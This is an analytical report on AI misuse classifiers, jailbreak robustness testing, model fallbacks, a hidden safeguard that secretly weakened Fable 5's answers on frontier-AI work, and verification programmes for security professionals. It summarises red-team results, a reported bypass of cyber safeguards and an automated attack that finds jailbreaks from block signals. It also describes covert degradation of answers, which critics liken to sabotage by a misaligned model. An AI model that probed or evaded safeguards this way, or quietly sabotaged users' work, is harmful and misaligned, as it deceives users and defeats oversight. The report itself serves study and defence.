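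The team then expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds, made the training data more varied and switched to a smaller classifier. With a constitution about chemical weapons, the new system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. When the team applied the same method to the wider constitution from the first test, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the rate with the chemical weapons constitution.

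The evidence for robustness is weaker than it first looks, because the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the version that refused 44% of traffic. In automated tests of the usable chemical-weapons version, the model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts with classifiers and 14% without them. That is a big improvement, but the tests used a fixed set of attempts, whereas a determined person can adapt to the defence.

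### Making the classifiers cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the system in three steps. The first step replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer can look harmless until it is read with its question. The exchange classifier was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

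They then put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. It checks every request and passes on only those that look suspicious, about 10% of traffic. Because it doesn't block anything itself, it can be set to flag requests on weak evidence. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request and the large one uses 3, then 100 requests take 100 units at the first stage and 30 at the second, for a total of 130 instead of the 300 needed to run the large classifier on everything. The first stage now accounts for 77% of the compute, so the next saving had to come from there.

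The last step was to replace the small classifier with a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it uses activations the main model has already produced. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

Two details of the probe's training affect how often it raises a false alarm. The researchers average its readings over 16 tokens, because otherwise one word with an unusually high reading could block a whole answer. They also changed how tokens are weighted, because the label "harmful" applies to an entire exchange, even if the first half was innocent. If two answers had the same opening and only one went on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm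 throughout the opening. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could treat the opening as harmless and react when the danger appeared.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems on cost relative to the oldest one, on how often paid attackers found a serious weakness, and on how much real traffic each refused.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Traffic refused |
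|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most impressive result. Refusals fell less than the paper's abstract and introduction suggest. Both compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% in the direct comparison, so the new rate is about a third lower. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it.

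The robustness figure for the final system is based on one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is worse than the rate measured for the oldest system. The better evidence is that in more than 1,700 hours, no attacker found a method that worked on all eight test questions. This also needs some caution, because experts outside the reward programme found such methods against the system in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

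A customer shouldn't expect Fable to refuse only 0.05% of requests. The researchers measured that rate in December 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a classifier for information about weapons. Fable 5 launched with classifiers that had a much wider scope. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a rate of under 5%, but that is for sessions, each of which may contain many requests. If a session had 20 requests and blocks were independent, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The wider scope probably explains most of the difference between 0.26% and 0.05%.

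An average false-positive rate also understates the rate for the customers most affected. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Both teams set thresholds using general conversations, which contain little specialised science. A genetics lab could therefore have a false-positive rate many times the published one, even if the published rate was measured correctly.

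### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's biology monitor, like its cybersecurity monitor, has two tiers. A topic filter selects traffic for a second check that takes more compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this filter with their own first stage, which screens for jailbreak attempts. The difference has since narrowed, because Anthropic's cybersecurity probe also selects traffic by topic.

A topic filter is simple to build, and its false alarms only use extra computing time, since a biology question that the second tier clears still gets answered. Its misses are more serious because the second tier never checks them. If the first tier forwards 98% of harmful requests and the second catches 97% of those, the whole system catches 95%. A provider therefore has to set the first tier to forward requests very broadly, so every question from a biologist gets the full inspection, while a payroll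 clerk's questions almost never do.

### Retraining after launch

Anthropic's first major retraining of a Fable classifier increased false positives. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it considered the behaviour to be in the safety margin, where a miss does little harm, but it still trained a new classifier. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

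By Anthropic's own account, programmers had more requests blocked to prevent something that weaker models could already do. The best defence of the change is that nobody can be sure in advance what else a bypass will make possible. The change also got the model back online, which presumably mattered more to most customers than the extra blocks.

On 7 August, Anthropic updated its biology classifier to narrow the broad block it had launched with. It repeated the whole procedure, starting with the constitution, whose rules it rewrote to exempt harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, developed new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

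The company presents this as a reduction in false positives and illustrates it with a diagram in which the boundary moves away from clearly harmless requests. But the rules and the classifier both changed. The rewritten constitution clearly allows questions about lab results, and retraining made the classifier better at distinguishing them from research. Customers can rely more on the change in the rules than on the classifier's improved accuracy. If the rules allow questions about cholesterol tests, most of them should get through, but the outcome for a question close to the research line remains hard to predict however good the classifier is.

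The 85% figure alone doesn't prove that the classifier improved. In the worked example above, raising the same classifier's threshold from medium to high cuts blocks by 89% and lets through 15 more harmful requests. To rule out a threshold change as the explanation, we would need the false-negative rate before and after the update. Anthropic's statement that the classifier would "generally trigger" on restricted content is reassuring but doesn't give that rate.

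### Two wordings of the 85% figure

The figure appeared again on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that "medical or biology questions" would have 85% fewer interventions. The August wording covers every biology-related fallback, including correct blocks on dual-use research. The September wording could cover the same fallbacks, or only those on harmless elementary and medical questions.

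The difference between the two readings is larger than it sounds. Of a hypothetical 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update, 100 were on restricted research and continue afterwards, and the other 900 were wrongful because the requests were harmless. If all fallbacks fell by 85%, 150 remain, of which 50 are wrongful, a 94% fall in wrongful fallbacks. If only wrongful fallbacks fell by 85%, 135 of them remain alongside the 100 correct ones, so the total falls by about 77% to 235. A clinic with only everyday questions would prefer the first reading, while a virology lab would see little improvement under either.

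The 85% reduction in fallbacks reported in September is most likely the August improvement reported again, because Anthropic's system card describes the biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 as the same as those on Fable 5. Two separate cuts of 85% would have left only about 2% of the original fallbacks, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests a fall that large.

### What the 60% figure for Fable 5.1 combines

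Axios also reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. According to Anthropic's system card, interventions should fall because the classifier's narrower scope excludes searches for flaws in source code, and because it triggers less often on defensive work that was never meant to be blocked, such as writing secure code, patching known flaws and responding to incidents. However, the wider safety margin adds blocks.

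A customer therefore can't tell from the 60% how much the classifier itself improved. Suppose a firm had 100 cyber blocks a month with Fable 5 and has 40 with Fable 5.1. If 50 of the original blocks were on searches for flaws in source code, the new scope removed those, and blocks on everything else fell from 50 to 40, or 20%. If 10 were on such searches, blocks on everything else fell from 90 to 40, or 56%. A firm that never searches for flaws gets only the reduction in other blocks, so its total may not fall by 60%.

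Anthropic tested the defensive part separately. It sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, and measured how many each classifier blocked. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. This is better evidence than the 60% figure that false positives fell, because the narrower scope can't explain the drop. But the test relies on the language model to identify defensive sessions, and that model may make some of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

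Fewer blocks would not be worth it for the public if more attacks got through, so the system card also reports robustness tests. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on a collection of harmful examples, so that test can no longer detect an improvement. An automated attacker with 400 calls per task did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions it got one with the help of a second, weaker model. Gray Swan, another outside tester, tried to extract useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and succeeded on two, both dual-use.

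These results support Anthropic's claim that it didn't lower the block rate simply by loosening the threshold. They are less informative about attackers who can work for months.

The remaining false positives still noticeably lower coding performance. Cybersecurity360's *Claude Fable 5.1 e Mythos 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks that a model carries out by itself. Fable therefore completed roughly one fewer task for every twelve that Mythos completed, and Anthropic attributes the gap mainly to tasks where Fable's cyber safeguards stepped in. Some of those tasks may have involved restricted techniques, so the interventions were not necessarily all false positives.

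The classifiers also seem to have remained less accurate in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, lists the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, which include biology but not cybersecurity. This is consistent with the greater overlap between legitimate and harmful uses in cybersecurity.

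Help Net Security reports that cyber blocks fell by about another 60% in early testing of Fable 5.2, compared with Fable 5.1. The two falls can't be multiplied to give a total reduction of 84%, because the earlier figure is a rate per session for some users and the later one is a count across three of Anthropic's products. Biology blocks fell by 40% and all blocks by 55%, which suggests that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity, if nearly all blocks were in these two fields.

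### Why the same question can get different treatment

A classifier may block a question that worked for a customer's colleague an hour earlier. The most common reason is probably that the classifier reads much more than the question. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, files, web search results, and content from connected services such as a document store.

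Two hospital technicians might both type "What temperature should I use for the next step?", one after attaching instructions for a routine blood test and the other after attaching a protocol for growing a virus. The second request is a virology question, so the scope requires the classifier to treat the two differently. A classifier that looked only at the last message would be easier to fool and less accurate.

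Blocks are harder to defend when the user didn't write the text that triggers them. A model that searches the web may pull in an unrequested article about an attack, and the article can trigger a block. This may partly explain why a security researcher found at launch that Fable 5 rejected a request to read a blog post. A long reference document that a firm's software adds to every request can also trigger blocks. Staff would then see harmless questions blocked without knowing that the document was the cause.

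The classifier also considers earlier messages, so if a user switches back to the original model after a fallback, the blocked request may still be in the conversation and trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the message before trying again.

Whether a request succeeds can depend as much on the reply as on the request, because an exchange classifier examines the reply as the model writes it. The model may word its reply differently each time, so one version might stay general and pass while another goes into laboratory detail and is cut off partway. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that a request near the line will work next time.

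The result can also depend on the model and the account. Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable's, while Opus 5 doesn't fall back on biology questions, so the same prompt can get different results from two models with nearly the same name. Anthropic's efforts to block fewer legitimate requests also include "a range of account trust signals." If those signals affect a decision, two customers who get different treatment may not find the reason by comparing their requests.

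## Choosing what a blocked user receives and is told

After a classifier flags a request, the provider must decide what to send back. This choice matters most when the classifier is wrong, because a customer may lose a minute to a clearly explained block but could lose a week to a deliberately worse answer that looks normal.

### Six possible responses

The simplest response is an error. If the message is generic, the user may think the service is down, but if it states a refusal, they know the provider blocked the request on purpose. The provider can also have another model answer (with or without telling the user), weaken the requested model's answer without disclosing it, or suspend the account, usually after a series of suspicious requests.

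| Response | What the user learns | What an attacker learns | Usefulness of the answer | Harm from a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic error | Something failed | Little, if it looks like an outage | None | Time lost on retries and debugging |
| Stated refusal | The provider declined, and perhaps why | This wording triggers the classifier | None | Delay while the user finds another source |
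| Fallback with notice | Another model answered | This wording triggers the classifier | Usually good, sometimes much weaker | A weaker answer, which the user can check |
| Fallback without notice | Nothing, unless the quality drops noticeably | Only what comparing answers reveals | Same as with notice | The user credits or blames the wrong model |
| Undisclosed weakening | Nothing | Only what comparing answers reveals | Unknown | The user may rely on a bad answer |
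| Suspension | Access is gone | Something was detected, but perhaps not what | None | All work stops, including unrelated work |

The two hidden responses are bad for honest users, so the case for them depends on what attackers learn. An attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it gets through. An honest researcher needs the same information to avoid wasting time. The provider usually can't tell which of them sent the request, so it can't give the information only to the researcher.

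Suspending the account avoids part of this problem. If the provider does so days later, the attacker may not know which request led to the suspension, and nobody has received a corrupted answer. But the attacker keeps whatever they obtained in the meantime, and can open another account more easily than a wrongly suspended company can.

Anthropic mostly uses responses that users can see. By default, its apps switch a blocked user to another model and tell them so. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. API developers get a refusal with a reason unless they opt in to a fallback. When OpenAI rerouted some GPT-5.3-Codex users in February 2026, they couldn't easily see that they had been switched.

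### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it listed three areas in which Opus 4.8 would answer instead: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on the outputs of a stronger one). Anthropic promised to announce every fallback in all three areas. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported the biology and cybersecurity restrictions on launch day. These blocks were therefore visible from the start, and the later dispute was not about them.

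Anthropic's announcement left out a fourth safeguard, which the company described on page 13 of the 319-page system card. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage in full. The safeguard targeted work on frontier large language models (LLMs), such as the software that spreads training over many machines, or the design of specialised chips. For such requests, Anthropic would "limit Claude's effectiveness", and the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". According to the card, Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model.

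Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. It also said that its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that the terms would not stop the companies most willing to break them.

The card listed three methods as examples. *Prompt modification* changes the model's input text, for instance by adding an instruction the user never sees. A *steering vector* is a set of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves most of the model unchanged, so a provider could in principle turn them on for only some requests. Anthropic did not specify in the card which of these it had used at launch.

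These methods can have side effects. Anthropic later disclosed that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what it called apparent distress in the model. It had fixed the distress by launch, according to its own measurements. The prototypes still suggest that it is hard to make a model worse at one kind of work without disturbing the rest of its reasoning.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The rate for those organisations could be far higher. If they accounted for all the affected requests and sent 1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect 3% of their requests. If they sent only 0.1% of traffic, it would affect 30%.

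### The objections and the reversal

The passage spread quickly after Jonathon Ready drew attention to it in a blog post, *Claude Fable5 is allowed to sabotage your app if you’re a competitor*. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible biology and cybersecurity filters, but asked why it had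 not built the same kind of filter for AI research.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself, hidden or not. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while obstructing everyone else, which would increase its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about the effect on researchers who build AI tools to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that companies use safety as a cover for monopoly.

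The critics quoted here were responding to what Anthropic had written, and none of them had caught Fable giving a weakened answer. That doesn't count for much in Anthropic's favour, because it had designed the safeguard so that users would not notice it.

Anthropic reversed the decision on 10 June, the day after launch. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason for the refusal. The company revised the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in its changelog.

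Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also justified it on national-security grounds, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own AI chips. The reversal therefore addressed Lambert's question about a visible filter but not Howard's objection. Willison welcomed the change and said that dropping the whole category would be better still. Lambert gave Anthropic credit for acting quickly but said it had not fully repaired the broken trust.

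Several reports got the original safeguard wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as a switch to a less capable model, as did Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. A fallback without notice would have been milder, because users would still have received another model's best effort. Some coverage also confused the hidden safeguard with the one against distillation, which protects Claude's outputs from being copied and whose blocks had been visible from launch. The hidden safeguard was meant to withhold engineering help, including from people with no interest in copying Claude.

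### Anthropic's argument for hiding it

Anthropic said in the statement announcing the change that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which the company said let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Telling users that a prompt was flagged does help attackers probe the safeguards, and hiding the flag removes that signal. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites an automated attack, published by the UK AI Security Institute, that found general jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers using only whether each prompt had triggered a flag.

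Hiding the safeguard does not remove every signal, though. A developer who asks for faster training code can run the code and time it. One commenter on the same post expected a state-backed rival to learn within hours how to recognise a weakened answer. Another replied that this would be hard for someone who had never seen the model's full ability in the field. The first commenter is probably right about code, because a rival can compare Fable's work with that of its own engineers or another model. The second has a point about open-ended advice, where there may be nothing to compare the answer with. Hiding the safeguard would have made probing slower and more expensive but would not have stopped a well-funded laboratory.

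Anthropic has since made probing more expensive in another way, by charging for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-LLM classifiers block before the model has produced any output. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. The fee is unlikely to matter to a government, and honest customers also pay it when a classifier is wrong. But these customers know they were blocked and can complain about the charge.

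On this argument, a visible safeguard must also cover more requests, because the provider needs a safety margin if attackers can find the exact boundary. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), accepted this reasoning and thought Anthropic had hidden the safeguard to affect as few people as possible. Some evidence supports the reasoning. Anthropic warned after the reversal that users might experience more false positives, and a commenter on the forum post reported a fallback while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

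However, a visible safeguard doesn't have to stay broad. By September, Anthropic's help page listed frontier-LLM development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. The page gives no figures, so the rate may still be higher than it was for the hidden version. Even so, Anthropic was confident enough in the category's accuracy to charge customers for blocks after it had been visible for only three months.

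Speed is the weakest part of the argument, because Anthropic announced a visible replacement within about a day of launch and began introducing it that week. It could therefore have launched with a visible safeguard after a short delay, or on the same day with more false positives. It had already accepted many false positives in biology and cybersecurity to launch early.

The forum post also asks why, if hiding a safeguard makes it so much stronger, Anthropic did not hide the ones in biology and cybersecurity, where misuse could do more damage. One good reason may be that a hidden safeguard in cybersecurity could mislead legitimate customers. Suppose a company asks a model to look for flaws in its software, and a hidden safeguard makes the model report that there are none. The company then releases software with flaws the model could have found, whereas a refusal would have led the company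 to use another tool.

### What a hidden mistake costs

Anthropic's case depended on there being few false positives, but the harm from each one matters too. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly affects 100 requests, and each user loses ten minutes reading the notice and checking the weaker model's answer. That adds up to 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. If a hidden safeguard wrongly affects only ten requests, but an engineer spends eight hours debugging each one, the total is 80 hours. With these invented numbers, the hidden safeguard is better only if its mistakes waste less than 100 minutes each on average.

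Debugging can take a long time when the intervention is hidden, because the user has no reason to suspect the provider. If code from the model trains a new system badly, the researcher may check the data, then the settings, then the idea behind the experiment. Tech Defused's *Anthropic released its most powerful public model and secretly made it worse* notes that a researcher could not distinguish a failed experiment from a bug or a hidden intervention. The researcher would also pay the model's full price for every retry.

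Some of the damage could reach people who never use the model. If a researcher abandons a good method because a weakened implementation failed, and then publishes the negative result, others may abandon it too. Researchers who measure the model's abilities would face a similar problem. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a worry that academics could not benchmark Fable properly. A low score on designing training software might reflect the model's real limits or the safeguard, so the published figure would be misleading. Outside estimates of how fast AI could improve itself would then be too low, even though Anthropic adopted the safeguard out of concern about that kind of progress.

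Hidden mistakes also tend to last longer, because nobody can report them. The visible biology classifier made some absurd mistakes at launch. Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and got a downgrade. According to Silicon Canals, a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that the classifier triggered in coding sessions where the user had typed only "Hello". But users could see and publicise these mistakes, and the protein question was getting a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article. Complaints may not have caused the change, but Anthropic says that reports of wrongful blocks help it narrow its safeguards.

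The greatest harm is probably the loss of trust among people whom the safeguard never affected. Mowshowitz argues that a visible downgrade in 0.3% of cases would be much less disruptive than a hidden one in 0.03%, if the hidden one makes people worry about 3% of their queries. His percentages are hypothetical, but this kind of worry does occur. The forum poster had talked to many friends who work on AI safety, and hardly any could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard. They were very hesitant to use Fable at all.

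Publishing the policy made this worse in one respect, because users knew enough to suspect any disappointing answer but could not check a particular one. Keeping the policy secret as well would have avoided the suspicion for a while, but it would have been a much more serious deception. Anthropic deserves some credit for writing the policy down, although a customer who read only the launch announcement would have concluded that every intervention was visible.

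Mowshowitz also offers a partial defence. He says every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects, and users can't see this either. The comparison is fair for the final answer, but training changes the model for everyone, so a customer who tests the model also tests its trained limits. A safeguard that switches on for selected requests can leave test results unchanged and then weaken the model's answers in real work. For a customer who wants predictable behaviour, that is a much bigger problem than a known weakness.

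The system card itself lists undermining research at other AI developers among the ways a misaligned model could cause harm. The hidden safeguard was similar but far more limited, and Anthropic, not the model, made the decision. An affected developer could not have told the safeguard from sabotage by a misaligned model, and would have had one more explanation to rule out when investigating suspicious output.

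### Is a weaker model's answer a service or a substitution?

Even with a notice, a fallback gives customers an answer from a model they didn't ask for. Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic was never going to offer the public an unrestricted Mythos. In his view, the realistic alternative was for customers to get Opus in every case instead of 5% of them.

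Anthropic's own test results support the claim that a fallback is useful. On version 2.1 of the Terminal-Bench programming test, Mythos 5 scored 88%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a safeguard intervened and Opus finished the task. If those attempts had stopped and counted as failures, Fable could not have scored more than 79.1%, so the fallback added at least five percentage points to Fable's score.

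The same figures suggest that a fallback in the middle of a task can reduce the chance of success. If the whole gap between Mythos and Fable came from the interrupted attempts, the success rate on those attempts fell by about 18 points, whereas Opus was only about five points behind Mythos over the full test. The interrupted tasks may have been especially hard for Opus, or Opus may have done poorly at continuing another model's work. Each score comes from only a few hundred attempts, so chance may also account for part of the gap.

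Individual experiences vary in the same way. The commenter whose mathematics question went to Opus said the work was so good that he would not have noticed the change if he had not been told. Another commenter asked for help with a debugging tool and was switched to Opus by a cybersecurity fallback, but Opus did not recognise the idea he was describing. He explained what had happened in a new conversation, and Fable helped him build the tool.

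Whether an answer from Opus helps a customer who asked for Fable depends on why they chose Fable. Someone who wants a working program may not care which model wrote it. But the hospital software firm has tested only Fable for clinical use, and even an excellent answer from Opus would spoil the results of a researcher who is measuring Fable. These customers would be better off with a refusal.

A fallback to another model is fairest when the customer can decline it in advance. Anthropic's apps switch models by default, but customers can choose a setting that pauses the conversation instead. When Opus answers in place of Fable, Anthropic charges Opus's rate, though customers may still have to pay for the blocked request.

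### What a sufficient notice contains

A notice should make clear that a safeguard intervened, so that nobody mistakes the block for an outage or for the model being unable to do the task. It should also name the model that wrote the answer, not just call it "a less capable model", because the replacement can vary. With Fable 5.1, Opus 5 takes over biology and chemistry requests, while Opus 4.8 takes over those about offensive cybersecurity. The name should stay attached to the answer, as Anthropic's label does, because a colleague may read the conversation after a temporary banner has disappeared.

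Users also need to know how long the change lasts. After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. A biologist who triggers a block with one question about a toxin could spend the rest of the afternoon asking Opus statistics questions that Fable would have answered.

The reason given for a block is harder to get right, because a detailed explanation also helps attackers. A broad category such as "biology" gives attackers little they don't already know from their own request, but it is useful to an honest user, especially when it is obviously wrong, as with the debugging question. The classifier's score or the exact words that triggered it would help attackers much more, so a provider has good reason to withhold them.

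The source of the trigger, which may be text the user didn't write, falls between these two. If the notice identified an attached file as the source, the user could remove it and continue. An attacker could use the same hint to narrow down what to change, but only to the level of a whole document. That risk seems worth taking for ordinary business use, though it may not be in virology.

Finally, the user needs to know what they can do next. A good notice for a pharmacist might read: "A biology safeguard stopped Fable 5 from answering. Opus 5 wrote this reply and will continue the conversation unless you switch back. You can edit your question or report a mistake." This notice takes a few seconds to read and contains nothing that would help someone build a weapon.

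The notice also has to reach the person who relies on the answer. When the pharmacist uses another firm's product, Anthropic sends the notice to that firm's software, and the firm decides what to show on the screen. If the product shows only the reply, the pharmacist will assume that Fable wrote it, even though Anthropic disclosed the switch.

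## Verifying professionals and giving them wider access

Even a clear notice leaves a penetration tester without an exploit for her client's test. She needs verified access to get the exploit from the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic follow much the same steps. A person or organisation applies and describes the work. The provider checks who the applicant is and, for riskier work, asks for evidence of professional standing. If it approves an organisation, an administrator there chooses which staff or projects get the access. Certain models then refuse or block fewer requests from approved users. The provider keeps monitoring these users, because checking someone's identity doesn't show how they will use the access.

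Approval for biology work doesn't extend to cybersecurity, or vice versa. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the programme of that name (CVP) adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards. A vaccine maker's security team with CVP approval could get help with an exploit and still have its virology questions blocked.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It later used the programme to decide who could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused less security work and could search compiled software for malware and flaws, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

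The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products. Individuals and organisations can apply for its first tier, Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work. Only organisations can apply for the second, Daybreak Red, which adds authorised security assessments and vulnerability research. A commercial contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

OpenAI checks individual applicants' government ID through the identity company Persona. It also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Once approved, applicants must protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small device holding a login credential that can't be copied, so a thief with only the password can't sign in. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify.

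Biometric Update reported a deadline of 1 September 2026 for existing members to comply, and OpenAI later gave 1 October. A user who no longer has a qualifying key on the account can lose approval. To regain it, the user must add a new key, repeat the identity check and wait for a new decision.

Approved customers still have to turn Daybreak on. For the API, an owner of the organisation enables it for a project other than the default one, and the developer then adds a setting to each request. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user turns on a toggle. A request to GPT-6.1 Terra gets the standard safeguards if it lacks the setting or goes through Chat Completions, another of OpenAI's interfaces. An ordinary answer doesn't show whether Daybreak was on, so a team may wrongly believe for weeks that it has wider access, until the model refuses a request.

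Keeping the access off by default is sensible, since most of a company's software doesn't need a model that helps with attacks. But it also means that an approved company can send the same model two identically worded requests and get different results because of a setting.

OpenAI bans the use of Daybreak in products for customers. The hospital software firm's engineers could use it to look for flaws in their own code, but the firm couldn't send it requests from hospital staff. OpenAI has checked the firm but not its users, so without the ban an attacker could get access to the relaxed model by signing up for the product. A firm that wants to offer such a service has to go through a separate partner programme.

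### Approval on one model and its successor

OpenAI decides model by model what each tier gets. In November 2026 the arrangement was roughly this:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
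| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol. If she upgrades to GPT-6.1 Sol, the standard safeguards return. She can't apply for Red because she isn't an organisation, so she has to choose between the newer model and the wider access. Her friend, who has only Blue personally but works at a company with Red approval, still gets fewer refusals on GPT-6.1 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol.

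OpenAI has a good reason for this, because a newer model can do more damage if misused, and a check strict enough for GPT-6 Sol may not be strict enough for its successor. OpenAI has also said it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users. Still, a customer can't infer from an existing approval how the next version will behave, even when the model's name barely changes.

Anthropic has promised more continuity, saying that each tier of its programme includes "new models moving forward". It added Mythos 5.2 to every tier when the model came out in November. However, the promise doesn't cover how much a new model's classifiers will block, so approved users should still test each one on their own work.

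### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, CVP had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic gave organisations access to Mythos separately, through an invitation-only scheme called Project Glasswing, which had about 200 member firms in June (Fortune, 2026). On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two schemes and created three tiers.

| Tier | Work it adds | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
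|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Red Team reviews have been taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. Glasswing members moved into this top tier without a new review for the models they already used.

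The evidence Anthropic wants for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company's own testing team must show that the company has a serious security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can instead show a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A small firm with no such credential can qualify if it has been in business for a year, employs two certified testers and can supply a redacted report or a client reference.

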